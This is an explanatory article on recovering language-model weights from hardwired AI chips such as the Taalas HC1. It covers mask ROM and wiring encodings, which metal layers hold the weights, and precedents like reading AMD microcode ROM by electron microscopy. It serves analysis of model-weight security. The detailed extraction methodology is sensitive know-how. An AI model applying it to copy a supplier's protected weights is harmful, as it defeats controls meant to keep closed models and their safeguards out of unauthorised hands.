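# Extracting model weights from hardwired AI chips by physical reverse engineering

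## What is a hardwired AI chip, and what would extracting its weights mean?

A hardwired AI chip can run only one AI model, because the factory builds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, into the chip's wires and transistors. Ordinary AI chips can run different models because they load the weights into memory. The main example of a hardwired chip so far is the HC1, which the Toronto startup Taalas presented in February 2026.

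Physical reverse engineering means working out what a chip contains by taking it apart. An analyst strips off the layers one at a time, photographs each through an electron microscope, and decodes the images. The weights in a hardwired chip are a physical pattern, so in principle the same method should recover them, and whoever did this could run the model on other machines. No one is publicly known to have done this to a language-model chip.

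### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a long calculation. Software turns text into numbers and passes them through dozens of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies simple functions to the sums. The result is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's architecture is the plan of the calculation, including how many layers there are, how wide they are, and what connects to what. The same architecture with different weights is a different model, and with random weights it produces gibberish.

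Training is the search for good weights. The developer starts with random numbers, has the model predict text, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction less wrong, repeating this over trillions of tokens. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* puts the cost of training models in the billions of dollars. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions. The weights stay the same during inference, for every user and every question, which is why a chip designer can consider fixing them in metal.

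A developer can also train finished weights a little further on new data. This changes how the model behaves for a small fraction of the original cost, but it requires editable weights.

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits than the 16 or so that developers commonly use. For example, dividing the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.05 and −0.44 by 0.06 and rounding to the nearest whole number gives 5, −2, 1 and −7, which each fit into four bits. Multiplying these by 0.06 gives 0.30, −0.12, 0.06 and −0.42. Errors of this size often cause only a modest loss in the model's quality. The 0.06 is called a scale factor, and a whole block of weights usually shares one, so storing it takes very little extra space. Without it, the 5 and the −7 can't be converted back into weights.

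### Transistors, wires and masks

A chip factory makes billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, on the surface of a slice of silicon. It then stacks layers of metal wiring above them, with insulation in between. Engineers number these metal layers upward from M1. Short vertical metal plugs called vias connect wires on adjacent layers. The lowest wires are generally the finest because they have to reach individual transistors, while the thick wires at the top carry power and long-distance signals.

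The factory uses light to shape each level of the chip. It coats the silicon with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it from a mask, a plate that carries the design for that level. It then washes away part of the film, etches or fills the uncovered areas, and repeats the process with another mask for the next level up. A set of masks is expensive, but the factory can reuse it to make many copies of the same chip.

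A mask can carry data as well as wiring. The designer can store a 1 by placing a via at a given spot or a 0 by leaving it out, and the value is then fixed for the life of the chip. This kind of memory is called mask ROM (read-only memory). It keeps its contents without power, and every chip made from the same masks has the same contents, so an analyst who ruins one sample loses only the price of another.

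### Loading the weights or building them in

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which can run any model that fits in their memory. A GPU keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and lose their contents when the power goes off. A GPU therefore ships without a model, and a government that buys ten thousand of them still has to get the weights separately.

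The traffic between memory and processor is also what limits speed. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* gives a figure of 7 terabytes a second for the memory of Microsoft's Maia 200, a recent general-purpose AI chip. A model with 8 billion weights at one byte each takes up 8 gigabytes, and to produce the next token for one user the chip has to fetch practically all of it. Seven terabytes divided by 8 gigabytes gives a ceiling of roughly 875 tokens a second for a single conversation, generating one token at a time, however fast the processor does its sums. (This is simple arithmetic, not a measurement. Operators get more out of each fetch by serving many users at once.)

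A hardwired chip does not have to fetch its weights, because each one sits where the multiplication happens. However, SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains that a Taalas chip can run only the model built into it, so switching to a different model requires manufacturing another chip.

### The Taalas HC1

The HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in mid-2024. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on its N6 process, a "6 nanometre" generation (the name need not match the size of any feature on the chip). According to The Next Platform, the chip has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that current equipment can print in one piece. A card with one HC1 draws about 200 watts.

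The HC1 averages about 10 million weights per square millimetre. The density in the hardwired part must be higher, because the chip also has a good deal of SRAM, rewritable memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Taalas uses the SRAM for intermediate results from the conversation so far and for adapters, which are small sets of changeable weights that adjust a fixed model's behaviour. The owner of an HC1 can therefore tune the model somewhat, but cannot change the 8 billion hardwired weights.

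Taalas has been secretive about how the hardwired part encodes a weight, and the details it has released do not quite agree. Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive, told The Next Platform that a single transistor stores four bits and does the associated multiplication. heise online describes a proprietary 3-bit format combined with 6-bit parameters, and says the company concedes some loss of quality. Perhaps both are true of different parts of the design. Either way, at three to six bits per weight, an analyst would be trying to read between 3 and 6 gigabytes off the silicon for a model with 8 billion weights, compared with 16 gigabytes for the same model at 16 bits per weight.

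Taalas changes only two metal layers to put a different model on the chip. SiliconANGLE puts the total at more than 100 layers, which presumably counts every patterned level in the manufacturing process, since the wiring alone has far fewer. If the company's account is right, everything that distinguishes one model from another is in those two layers. Taalas says it can go from a finished set of weights to working cards in two months. Its vice president of products, Paresh Kharya, says that training a model costs 100 times as much as having the chips made for it in reasonable volumes. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but if they are even roughly right, making a chip for one model or one customer could make sense.

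The speed figures also come from Taalas, which claims about 17,000 tokens a second for each user and ran the published tests itself. heise online cites 230 tokens a second for Nvidia's H200 GPU on the same model, from Nvidia's own data, and 1,936 for Cerebras's specialised chips, from independent benchmarks. The comparison with the GPU is inexact because the HC1 runs a more coarsely quantised model than GPU benchmarks typically do. heise online's reporter got almost 16,000 tokens a second from Taalas's public demonstration chatbot. That was an informal test, but the claim is evidently not off by a factor of ten.

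Ljubisa Bajic, Lejla Bajic and Drago Ignjatovic founded Taalas in 2023. All three had previously worked at AMD and then at Tenstorrent, another AI chip company. A team of 24 built the HC1 for about $30 million. Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* reports that the company raised $169 million in February 2026, bringing its total funding to around $219 million.

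AMD, a large American chip designer and the founders' former employer, then bought the company. AMD (2026) announced a definitive agreement on 6 August 2026, subject to regulatory approval, and gave no price. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, reports that AMD declared the purchase complete on 17 November, and cites AMD's quarterly report for a price of about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. The German investor page *AMD-Aktie* (2026) gives the same completion date and notes that AMD's own notices name neither a price nor a date for the first products. The $2.9 billion figure is therefore the press's reading of a filing, and AMD's firm commitment may be nearer $1.5 billion. AMD says it will work the technology into its AI accelerators and build systems that combine it with its GPUs.

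### What counts as extraction

Photographing a chip is not the same as having the model. Extraction here means recovering the weights accurately enough to run the model on other hardware, and for that an analyst needs four things:

1. the bits that the chip stores for each weight;
2. the order of the weights, meaning which place in the calculation each one belongs to;
3. the scale factors that turn the stored bits back into numbers of the right size;
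4. the architecture.

The analyst uses a microscope to read the bits. This means finding every place where the pattern could differ from one model to another and correctly identifying what is there, several billion times. Some mistakes are tolerable, since a model that still works after quantisation can also work with a little more noise.

An analyst must also recover the order of the weights. A model's weights form large tables, and a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. The chip's designers place those entries to suit the wiring, so the physical layout may not resemble the table. Even an analyst who reads every bit correctly can't rebuild the model without knowing how the entries are ordered. The units inside a layer have no natural sequence, so they can be renumbered without harm if everything connected to them is reordered to match, but scrambling beyond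 that destroys the model.

Without the scale factors, the analyst would know that one weight is five times another in the same block, but not how that block compares with the next. The codes may also not be plain whole numbers. In a proprietary format like the HC1's, each three-bit pattern can stand for any value the designers chose, and the analyst would have to work out the list. According to heise online, Taalas's next-generation HC2 will use standardised 4-bit floating-point numbers, which should make this step easier because their meaning is public.

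An open model's architecture is public, but the analyst would have to infer a secret model's architecture from the circuit. This would mean drawing up a netlist, which lists the components and the connections between them, and recognising the parts of a language model in it. The circuit of a general-purpose chip would reveal little about the model's architecture, but a chip that runs only one model has to contain that architecture in some form. The table that converts text into token numbers is a minor additional piece, and is most likely part of ordinary software on the computer next to the chip.

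Even a perfect extraction yields only the quantised model, whose weights have already been rounded, because the chip does not contain the developer's original 16-bit weights. Training a second model to imitate the chip's answers is different from extraction because the resulting model, though possibly useful, will not have the same weights.

### Why it matters for closed models

Months of laboratory work to extract the HC1's weights would produce only a slightly degraded copy of a file anyone can download for free, because Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model on the chip. The model also runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card, according to heise online. The HC1 would still make a decent practice target, because an analyst could check the results against the published weights.

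Closed models are different because their developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell only access. Taalas has so far worked with open models. The Next Platform finds it "not hard to imagine" Anthropic and OpenAI ordering chips for their models, but this is a journalist's speculation, and the report gives no sign that either company has done so. A model of that class would also not fit on one chip. Taalas expects its next generation to hold up to 20 billion weights per chip. At that density, a model with a trillion weights needs 50 chips, each with a different pattern, and extracting the whole model would require obtaining and reading all 50.

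A supplier may want to let another country use a strong model without letting it copy or retrain the model. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and sells access, it keeps the weights, but the customer depends on a connection that the supplier can cut or monitor. If the supplier sends the weights as a file, the customer is independent and can do anything with them, including training away any restrictions the developer put in. Hardwired chips seem to avoid both problems, since the customer could own them and run them in its own buildings with no outside connection, while the weights stay fixed in the metal. This works only if the customer can't read the weights off the chips. The customer might be a capable state, meaning a government with advanced chip-analysis laboratories, specialist staff and as many sample chips as it is willing to destroy. If such a state can extract the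 weights, it can copy and retrain the model as if the supplier had sent the file.

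## Where in the chip are the weights?

The layers an analyst needs to examine depend on how the designers encoded the weights in the hardwired chip. They can store the weights in a mask ROM, encode each weight in the destination of a wire, or build a separate small multiplier for each weight. Taalas says the HC1 uses mask ROM. The other two approaches exist as published designs for language models, but there is no public record of anyone manufacturing either at that scale.

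### Mask ROM

A mask ROM is a grid of transistors. Horizontal wires called word lines switch on one row at a time, and vertical wires called bit lines carry out that row's contents. MSOE's *ROM* (2021), a set of engineering lecture slides, explains that each cell stores its bit by either having or lacking a working connection to these lines. In a via ROM, every cell has a complete transistor, and in cells that should lack a connection, the designer leaves out the via that would join the transistor to the bit line. In a diffusion ROM, the designer instead leaves out part of the transistor itself, in the silicon.

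An analyst needs a clear image of one level of the chip to read a via ROM, but has to strip off all the wiring and look at the silicon surface to read a diffusion ROM.

The vias can also be near the top of the chip. In a Motorola patent application filed in 2001, Parris, Morton and colleagues bring a terminal of each transistor up through the stack to a small pad in the final metal layer. The bit is 1 if a via joins the pad to a signal line and 0 if the via is missing. They presumably chose this design so that the factory could make most of the chip in advance and add the data last. An analyst working down from the top also reaches the data first.

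A cell can hold more than one bit if it has more than two states. Shirriff's *Two bits per transistor* describes the ROM in Intel's 8087, a chip that did fast arithmetic for the original IBM PC. Each cell stored one of four values, which made the ROM twice as dense as a normal one. A four-bit cell needs 16 states, and an analyst has to tell them all apart.

### How Taalas might fit a weight into one transistor

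One transistor can't multiply two numbers in any ordinary sense, so Taalas's claim to store four bits and multiply with a single transistor needs explaining. The Next Platform quotes Ljubisa Bajic calling the method "a clever trick that we don't want to broadcast." He also said it is fully digital, so it presumably doesn't rely on measuring small differences in current.

Taalas's patent filings are the best public guide to where the weights are. Trea's *Lejla Bajic*, a page listing one founder's patents, shows four Taalas applications published between January and July 2025. One of them, *Large Parameter Set Computation Accelerator Using Memory with Parameter Encoding*, covers a bank of multipliers, a set of cells that store addresses, and a circuit that uses each address to select one of the multipliers' outputs. The following explanation of how the HC1 works is inferred from that filing,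 and Taalas has not confirmed it.

A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so a given input can produce only 16 different products. In a 4,096-by-4,096 table, each input must be multiplied by 4,096 weights. The chip can therefore do 16 multiplications per input instead of 4,096, put the results on 16 wires, and run those wires past all 4,096 cells, where each cell only has to connect to the wire carrying the product for its weight.

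Suppose the input is 3 and one of the weights is 5. The wire reserved for the value 5 carries 15, and the cell for this weight connects to that wire, so its transistor lets the 15 through. The transistor has stored four bits, because its connection is one choice out of 16. It has also "done" the multiplication, although the actual arithmetic happened in a shared circuit somewhere else. (A product has several bits, so the wire would have to carry them one after another, or else each "wire" is really a small bundle.)

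The public figures for the HC1 fit this reading. They imply about 6.6 transistors per weight, and some of those must be in the SRAM. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) gives an average of 42.5 transistors for a circuit that multiplies by one fixed 4-bit weight. If the HC1's multipliers are anywhere near that size, it can't have one for each weight, so the weights must share multipliers in some way. This doesn't prove the claim about one transistor, since three or four transistors per weight might fit too.

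If the inference is right, an analyst has to find out which of 16 wires each cell connects to. The position of the connection would encode the weight, whereas an ordinary via ROM stores a bit as the presence or absence of a connection. With the 3-bit format that heise online reported, there would be only eight candidate wires. At the HC1's average density, each weight has at most about 0.1 square micrometres, a square roughly 320 nanometres on a side, and all the candidate positions have to fit within that area.

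Two other titles hint at complications. *Multibit High Density Read Only Memory Using Multiple Reference Biases* suggests a cell that connects to one of several fixed voltages. The chip would work differently, but the analyst would still need to find which line each cell joins. *Mask Programmable ROM Using Shared Connections* suggests that neighbouring cells share contacts to save space. In that case one via could affect two cells, and the analyst would need to work out the sharing rule before turning vias into numbers. The rule should be the same over the whole array.

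In the filings, the changeable connections appear to be near the top of the stack, which would be convenient for both the factory and the analyst. But Taalas has not said which two metal layers of the HC1 it changes for a new model.

Academic groups have published related cell designs, so Taalas's claims are not the only evidence for the basic idea. *Cramming More Weight Data Onto Compute-in-Memory Macros* presents what it describes as the first one-transistor ROM cell that stores several bits and takes part in multi-bit multiplication. Two designs from 2025 apply ROM to language models. ROMA keeps a quantised model in ROM and its adapters in SRAM. BitROM is for models whose weights are only −1, 0 or 1, and stores two weights on each transistor. An analyst would have to distinguish nine possible states per transistor, compared with 16 in a 4-bit cell, but would lose two weights for each cell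 misread.

### Wires that stand for weights

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designed chips that hardwire a model without memory cells. Their design is for gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights that are already in a 4-bit format. It would take 16 chips made with a 5 nm process. The team laid out and simulated the circuits but did not manufacture the chips.

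The basic unit of the design is a "neuron", a circuit that computes one output number by adding up 2,880 inputs, each multiplied by its weight. There are only 16 different weights, so many inputs share the same one, and the circuit can add those inputs together before multiplying, because *ax*₁ + *ax*₂ = *a*(*x*₁ + *x*₂). Each neuron therefore has 16 regions, one for each weight value, and each input has a wire to the region for its weight. The neuron multiplies each region's total by that region's weight and adds up the 16 results.

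A smaller neuron with four inputs and four regions shows how this works. The regions stand for the weights −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the wires run as follows:

| Input | Its value at the moment | Region its wire reaches |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 5 | 2 |
| *x*₂ | 3 | −1 |
| *x*₃ | 1 | 2 |
| *x*₄ | 4 | 0 |

The region for 2 receives 5 and 1, adds them to get 6, and doubles the total to 12. The region for −1 receives 3 and gives −3. The region for 0 receives 4 and gives 0, and nothing reaches the region for 1. The neuron's output is 12 − 3 = 9, the same as multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results: 2×5 − 1×3 + 2×1 + 0×4 = 9.

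An analyst can get the weights by looking at where the wires end, without running the chip or knowing the input values. The wires from *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ end in the regions for 2, −1, 2 and 0, respectively. These four numbers are the weights, and they form one row of the model's table.

The analyst needs to know which weight each region represents, because otherwise the wires show only that *x*₁ and *x*₃ have the same weight. The analyst can identify each region's weight from the multiplier attached to it. In the small example, the analyst would look for the circuit that doubles its input.

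The real design adds up the inputs by counting. Inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, lowest digit first, and each region counts how many of its wires carry a 1. In the example, 5 is 101 in binary and 1 is 001. The region for 2 counts two 1s in the lowest place, none in the next and one in the third, so its total is 2×1 + 0×2 + 1×4 = 6. Such a counter is much smaller than a circuit that adds thousands of whole numbers.

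The number of inputs in each region depends on the model, but Liu and colleagues want the same silicon to work for any model of this shape. They therefore give each neuron 106 counters with 32 places each, and use the upper wiring to assign counters to regions as needed. This provides 3,392 places for 2,880 inputs, which is enough for any set of weights. Each of the 16 regions leaves at most 31 places unused in its last counter, so a neuron needs at most 2,880 + 16×31 = 3,376 places.

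An analyst would therefore have to trace the connections from each input to a counter and from each counter to a weight value. An error in tracing a counter could produce wrong values for up to 32 weights. The analyst can ignore which of the 32 positions in a counter a wire occupies, because position doesn't affect the sum.

All of this wiring is in metal layers M8 to M11. The transistors and the wiring below M8 are the same on all 16 chips. Dividing 120 billion weights by 16 gives about 7.5 billion per chip, and the chips average 827 square millimetres. That is slightly fewer weights per square millimetre than on the HC1, despite the newer process.

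A wire is harder to read than a ROM cell in one respect. The cell can be read from one small area, but the wire has to be followed from end to end, possibly through four layers and the vias between them. The analyst's images of those layers must line up well enough to show which wire meets which via. However, every input to a neuron should arrive at exactly one region, so software can flag a traced wire that ends nowhere or in two regions as a mistake. A ROM with one connection per cell allows a similar check, but a plain via ROM does not, because a missing via there is a valid 0.

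### A separate circuit for each weight

Fixed logic adapts the chip to the model the most. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes turning each weight into a multiplier that can multiply only by that number.

Li's example is the weight 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary, or a quarter plus an eighth. Dividing a binary number by four means moving its digits two places to the right, and dividing by eight means moving them three places. These shifts need no transistors on a chip, because the designer connects each wire to a different position. Multiplying by 0.375 therefore takes two shifts and one addition. If the input is 16, the shifts give 4 and 2, and the adder gives 6. Li estimates that this takes 16 logic gates (the small circuits that combine bits), compared with 250 for a multiplier that works for any weight.

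Li also allows subtraction where it saves operations. Seven can be written as 4 + 2 + 1, which takes two operations, or as 8 − 1, which takes one. Similarly, 0.375 can be written as a half minus an eighth, so an input of 16 gives 8 − 2 = 6. Two circuits that look different can therefore represent the same weight, so an analyst can't rely on a catalogue with one shape per number.

Some weights may have no circuit of their own. If one neuron needs 0.375 times an input and another needs 0.75 times the same input, the design software can build only the first circuit and double its output for the second neuron by shifting it one place to the left. Li says that software optimises the adders but does not describe this case. Sharing circuits in this way is common in chip design, though, and a designer would have little reason to avoid it.

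Other weights are missing from the chip. Li sets any weight smaller than 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) to zero and leaves out its multiplier, and expects this to apply to 15–25% of the weights in a typical quantised model. The analyst loses no information about the model on the chip, because those weights are zero in that model. But because of the gaps, the analyst can't find a particular weight by counting along a row of circuits.

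To read such a chip, the analyst would need its netlist, including the transistors and the fine wiring just above them. The netlist would be enough, however complex the circuits are and whichever multipliers share parts, because a neuron's output before any further processing is, up to rounding, the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The analyst could simulate the recovered circuit with one input set to a convenient value and the others set to zero, then divide that output by the input value to get the weight. Repeating this for every input gives the whole row of weights. The hard part is getting a netlist of that size with few enough errors.

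Probably no one could build a large language model this way, though. Li's model of the circuit uses 243 gates per weight, including the adders that collect the results. The simplest such gate has four transistors, so TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, would need about a trillion transistors, or 20 times as many as the HC1. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for gpt-oss 120B. They calculate that a chip set with separate circuits, at more than 200 transistors per weight, would cover 176,000 square millimetres even at 5 nm, more than 13 times the area of their wiring design.

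Li nevertheless says that TinyLlama would fit on one chip of 520 square millimetres at 28 nm. That estimate assumes instead that the weights sit in "physical ROM-like structures" at 0.12 square micrometres per bit. At that density, 1.1 billion four-bit weights take up about 530 square millimetres before any allowance for wiring. The gate counts and the area therefore describe two different chips. The one that fits is essentially a mask ROM, and an analyst would read it like one. This matters for Li's estimate that extraction would cost over $50,000, because a regular array is a much easier target than a trillion transistors of irregular logic.

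Li's evidence for the savings comes mainly from a Python simulation. In a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure, general multipliers took 1.81 times as much logic as fixed ones. This measured saving is much smaller than the factor of 4.85 in the simulation.

### Why the weights end up in a few layers

A fixed-logic chip changes almost everywhere when the weights change, so each new model needs a complete set of masks. Liu and colleagues estimate that a set costs around $30 million at 5 nm. Sixteen different chips would need 16 sets, or $480 million for masks alone, and the developer would have to pay again for the next version of the model.

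Their solution is to make 60 of the roughly 70 masks the same for all 16 chips and to put everything specific to the model in the rest. They estimate that this cuts mask costs by 86.5% for the first version. A later version with new weights and the same architecture can reuse the 60 common masks, which raises the saving to 92.3%. They expect total one-off costs of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for an update.

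They chose M8 to M11 for the same reason. The transistors and lowest wires of a 5 nm chip are so fine that the factory prints many of them with extreme ultraviolet light, which requires masks that cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. The factory can print M8 and above with older equipment, which produces lines about 40 to 45 nanometres wide in a single exposure. So it is cheapest to put the weights in relatively wide wires, well above the transistors.

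Taalas says it changes only two metal layers for each model, which probably explains much of its two-month turnaround. The economics are similar, because a chip for one model would be very difficult to sell at a sensible price if every model needed a whole new set of masks.

The parts of a chip that are the same for every model can't contain the weights. Confining a model to a few masks therefore confines its weights to a few layers, and an analyst can concentrate on those. An analyst who didn't know which layers held the weights could find them by comparing two chips made for different models, or any two of the 16 chips in Liu and colleagues' design, and looking for the layers that differ.

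The analyst still has to understand the common layers, because they show which region multiplies by which value and which input each wire carries. This takes much less work than reading the weights. Liu and colleagues build their array by repeating one group of neurons, so the analyst can study one copy in detail and assume that the others match.

An analyst may also be able to use what they learn from one chip to read the next. Llama's weights are published, so an analyst can practise on the HC1 and work out how the metal encodes them. If Taalas or AMD then used the same base design for a secret model, the analyst would already know how to decode it. A supplier could avoid this by changing the encoding for each customer, but if that meant changing the layers its chips have in common, it would lose some of the savings from sharing them.

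The encodings that are cheapest to manufacture therefore also put the weights in the most orderly and accessible places. A supplier could instead scatter the weights through the whole chip, but that would take more masks and, judging by the transistor counts for fixed logic, far more silicon.

### What the fixed pattern leaves out

Even a perfect reading of the hardwired layers may not yield everything needed to run the model.

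The largest set of weights that published designs leave off the chip is the embedding table, which turns each token into the list of numbers that enters the first layer. These numbers are weights because they come from training. Liu and colleagues keep their embedding tables in external memory, and Li leaves the lookup to the host, the ordinary computer the chip is attached to. For Llama 2 7B, one of Li's examples, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each makes about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the model. The model won't run without them, but the chip's owner can usually copy a table in ordinary memory with software. Unless the supplier has encrypted it, the table should be the easiest part of the model to get.

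The host in Li's design also calculates attention, which determines how much each earlier token matters to the current one. This step mostly combines intermediate results that the chip has already produced using the weights built into it. These results are stored in the KV cache, which is in the host's memory in Li's design and in SRAM on the HC1. The cache depends on the conversation and contains no weights, so an analyst can ignore it.

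Adapters are different because they contain weights. Taalas keeps them in SRAM. *The Model is The Computer*, a page on Taalas' website, says the company's hardwired models "support fine-tuning", meaning further training on new data. SRAM loses its contents without power, so an analyst who cuts up an unpowered chip will find the cells but no adapter. The adapter has to be stored outside the SRAM and loaded each time the chip starts. A customer who trained the adapter already has it. If the supplier trained it, the adapter may be the only part of the model that is not in the metal, and the supplier could try to use that as protection.

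How much this matters depends on how much the adapter does. Trea lists a Taalas patent application titled *Computing Architecture with Model Core and Fine-Tuning Portion*. A post in *Chat Jimmy*, a forum discussion of Taalas's demonstration chatbot, quotes a Taalas patent, quite possibly the same one, on storing a large model in "dense but noisy memory" and fine-tuning it to counteract the noise. A chip built this way would use its rewritable part to correct errors in the fixed part, so the weights in the metal alone would make a worse model than the one the customer uses.

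It isn't clear that the HC1 does this. Noise in the memory would be odd in a chip that Bajic calls fully digital, unless "noise" in the patent includes rounding errors from quantisation. Even if the fixed weights needed repair, an analyst who had recovered them could train a new adapter on other hardware, given some data and computing time.

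## How have secrets been read from earlier chips?

Researchers have used microscopes to recover secret code, stored data and circuits from finished chips. In the closest precedent for reading a hardwired AI chip, a team at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany recovered secret code from a mask ROM inside an AMD processor.

Analysts follow much the same steps in every case. They open the package, remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each layer in small overlapping pieces, and stitch the images together. Software then finds relevant features such as vias, wires and transistors, which the analysts decode into data or a netlist. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) survey these steps in *Hardware Reverse Engineering* and argue that reverse engineering always succeeds with sufficient resources, so the question is how much time and money it takes. This seems fair for the chips described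 below, whose secrets run to a few hundred kilobytes at most, but no public project has tried to extract gigabytes this way.

### Finding the bits in an AMD processor

Programs for ordinary PCs consist of x86 instructions. The processor carries out the simple ones directly, but for the complicated ones it looks up a series of smaller steps in a ROM on the chip. These steps make up the processor's microcode, which AMD and Intel keep secret.

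Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), read the microcode ROM of the Sempron 3100+, a 130 nm AMD desktop processor from 2004. (The date is from an online copy, but the team had done the work by 2018, when a follow-up paper built on it.) They chose this chip because it has the largest features in its processor family, which left more room for error when removing and photographing the layers.

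Koppe and colleagues needed only the processor's ROM, which they found with the help of an existing photograph of an almost identical chip. They concentrated on keeping that area flat as they worked down to it. The layers are so thin that if the polishing goes slightly deeper on one side, a single photograph shows parts of several layers. They say that analysing the entire processor would have required more careful layer removal and several months of imaging and processing.

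The team removed the layers by polishing and plasma etching, and found the regular grid of the ROM in the seventh layer. Its details were too small for an optical microscope, so they used a scanning electron microscope. Its greyscale images show different materials at different brightness levels, and the vias appeared as bright spots.

Each cell in this ROM has a via to either the left or the right bit line, depending on the value it stores. Connecting a cell to both lines would cause a short circuit, so the pictures should show exactly one via per cell. An analyst who sees none or two knows that the cell was misread. The HC1 may work similarly, if the inference from Taalas's patent filings is right, but each cell would connect to one of 16 lines.

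The ROM has three blocks of 30 kB, each divided into eight smaller arrays. The team ran the pictures through rompar, a free program that turns the positions of vias into 1s and 0s. They arbitrarily counted a via on the left as a 1, expecting to correct such details once they understood the patterns in the data.

### Putting the bits in order

The team still had to convert the raw 1s and 0s into code. The chip's designers had saved space by making every second column of cells a mirror image of its neighbour. Two neighbouring cells that store the same bit therefore have their vias on opposite sides, so reading every left via as a 1 gives a 1 and a 0. The team corrected this by inverting the bits in every second column. The arrangement of the bit lines also differs between segments of the array, so they had to adjust the inversion for each segment. Finally, they interleaved bits from several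 arrays to get complete 64-bit microcode instructions.

The processor runs these instructions in groups of three, called triads. Each ROM block supplies one of the three instructions, and a smaller fourth area holds a code that indicates which triad comes next. Koppe and colleagues could identify triads in their data but not the triads' addresses, so they couldn't tell which triads belonged to a particular x86 instruction.

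In *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2018), Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues worked out the order and counted 3,840 triads. At eight bytes per instruction, that makes 30,720 bytes per block, which agrees with the 30 kB in the other paper.

To find the order, the team compared the photographs with a working processor. They considered it infeasible to trace the circuit that turns an address into a place in the array, because the circuit is complicated and its wires run through several layers, each of which they would have had to expose and photograph.

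They first put known values into the processor's registers, the small stores it calculates with. They then made the processor run the triad at a chosen address and recorded which registers changed. They also wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the processor, and ran the triads from the photographs on it with the same starting values. If a photographed triad changed the registers in the same way as the triad at the chosen address, the two were probably the same.

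As an invented example, suppose register A holds 5 and register B holds 9. The processor runs the triad at address 700, and A changes to 14. In the emulator, only the triad at position 300 in the photographs has this effect, so address 700 corresponds to position 300.

Most triads were useless for this purpose. Some contained instructions that the team didn't understand well enough to imitate, some were in parts of the pictures that dust had made unreadable, and some made the team lose control of the processor. The method produced 54 pairs of addresses and positions, or about 1.4% of the triads, while AMD's published microcode updates had supplied only two pairs.

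The 54 pairs were enough because the designers had arranged the triads to suit the wiring rather than at random, and the team could guess what kinds of arrangement they might find. The team tried combinations of simple rules, such as counting backwards, swapping neighbouring triads and shuffling groups of 16, until the rules gave the right positions for the known pairs.

One of these shuffles works on 256 triads, divided into 16 groups. The first eight groups on the chip go, in order, to the even places in the address order (0, 2, 4, up to 14), and the other eight go to the odd places (1, 3, 5, up to 15). The combination of rules changes with each block of 256 triads. There are 15 blocks, and the team had to solve the last one by hand. With 54 pairs, they had fewer than four per block on average, but a rule that correctly predicts even a couple of positions out of 256 is unlikely to do so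 by chance.

The team then used what they knew about the ROM to write new microcode that changed how real processors carried out existing instructions. This would hardly have worked if they had got the order badly wrong. It is weaker evidence that they read the individual bits correctly, since a program can work without using most of the ROM. Kollenda and colleagues mention possible bit errors as well as the dust, but neither paper gives an error rate.

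The pictures also showed the SRAM that holds microcode updates. It stores 32 triads in roughly the space that the ROM uses for 256, so the ROM is about eight times as dense.

### Simulating the ROM of a secure chip

Tracing the address circuit can also work. Lanieri (2019) did this for the ROM of a security chip while interning at Texplained, a French hardware security company. His master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *Reverse engineering and analytic code extraction*, omits the names of the chip and its manufacturer.

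The ROM stored each bit as the presence or absence of a piece of metal in M1, the lowest layer of wiring. Lanieri's script turned each picture black and white, found the vertical wires, and checked each bit position along them for metal. Neighbouring pictures overlapped by about 20%. He read each picture separately and joined the results where the same sequences of bits appeared in both, instead of stitching the images together.

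He also needed to know how the chip finds a bit when it receives an address. Using pictures of the transistors and the four lowest metal layers, he identified the small circuits around the ROM and traced the wires between them to produce a netlist. He described the circuit in a language that chip designers use for simulation, added the bits from the photographs, and ran every possible address through the simulated ROM in order. The outputs were the contents of the ROM in the order the real chip would read them.

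With this method, the analyst doesn't have to guess how the designers scrambled the data, because the simulated circuit unscrambles it. Lanieri's ROM returned 34 bits at a time. Each bit came from a different run of 64 neighbouring cells, so adjacent bits in the array ended up in different words. Some of the outputs were also inverted. All this would have been hard to discover from the grid of bits alone.

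Many vias above M2 were faint or invisible in the pictures, and the images of M3 were poor in many places. Lanieri filled the gaps by looking at the layers above and below and by assuming that repeating patterns continued. An analyst could do the same for the repetitive parts of a hardwired AI chip, such as the wires that carry inputs to the array, but not for the weights, because knowing the neighbouring weights does not reveal a missing one.

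Lanieri's figures for the four memory banks add up to 1.67 million bits, or about 209 kB. He gives the total as 104 kB, apparently because he counted only one bank of each of the two sizes. The work took less than three months, and he puts its cost very roughly at €30,000, including equipment and expertise. He had no previous experience of reverse engineering, but he had a well-equipped laboratory and expert colleagues. The project is therefore better evidence of the cost to an organisation with a suitable laboratory than to an individual starting from nothing.

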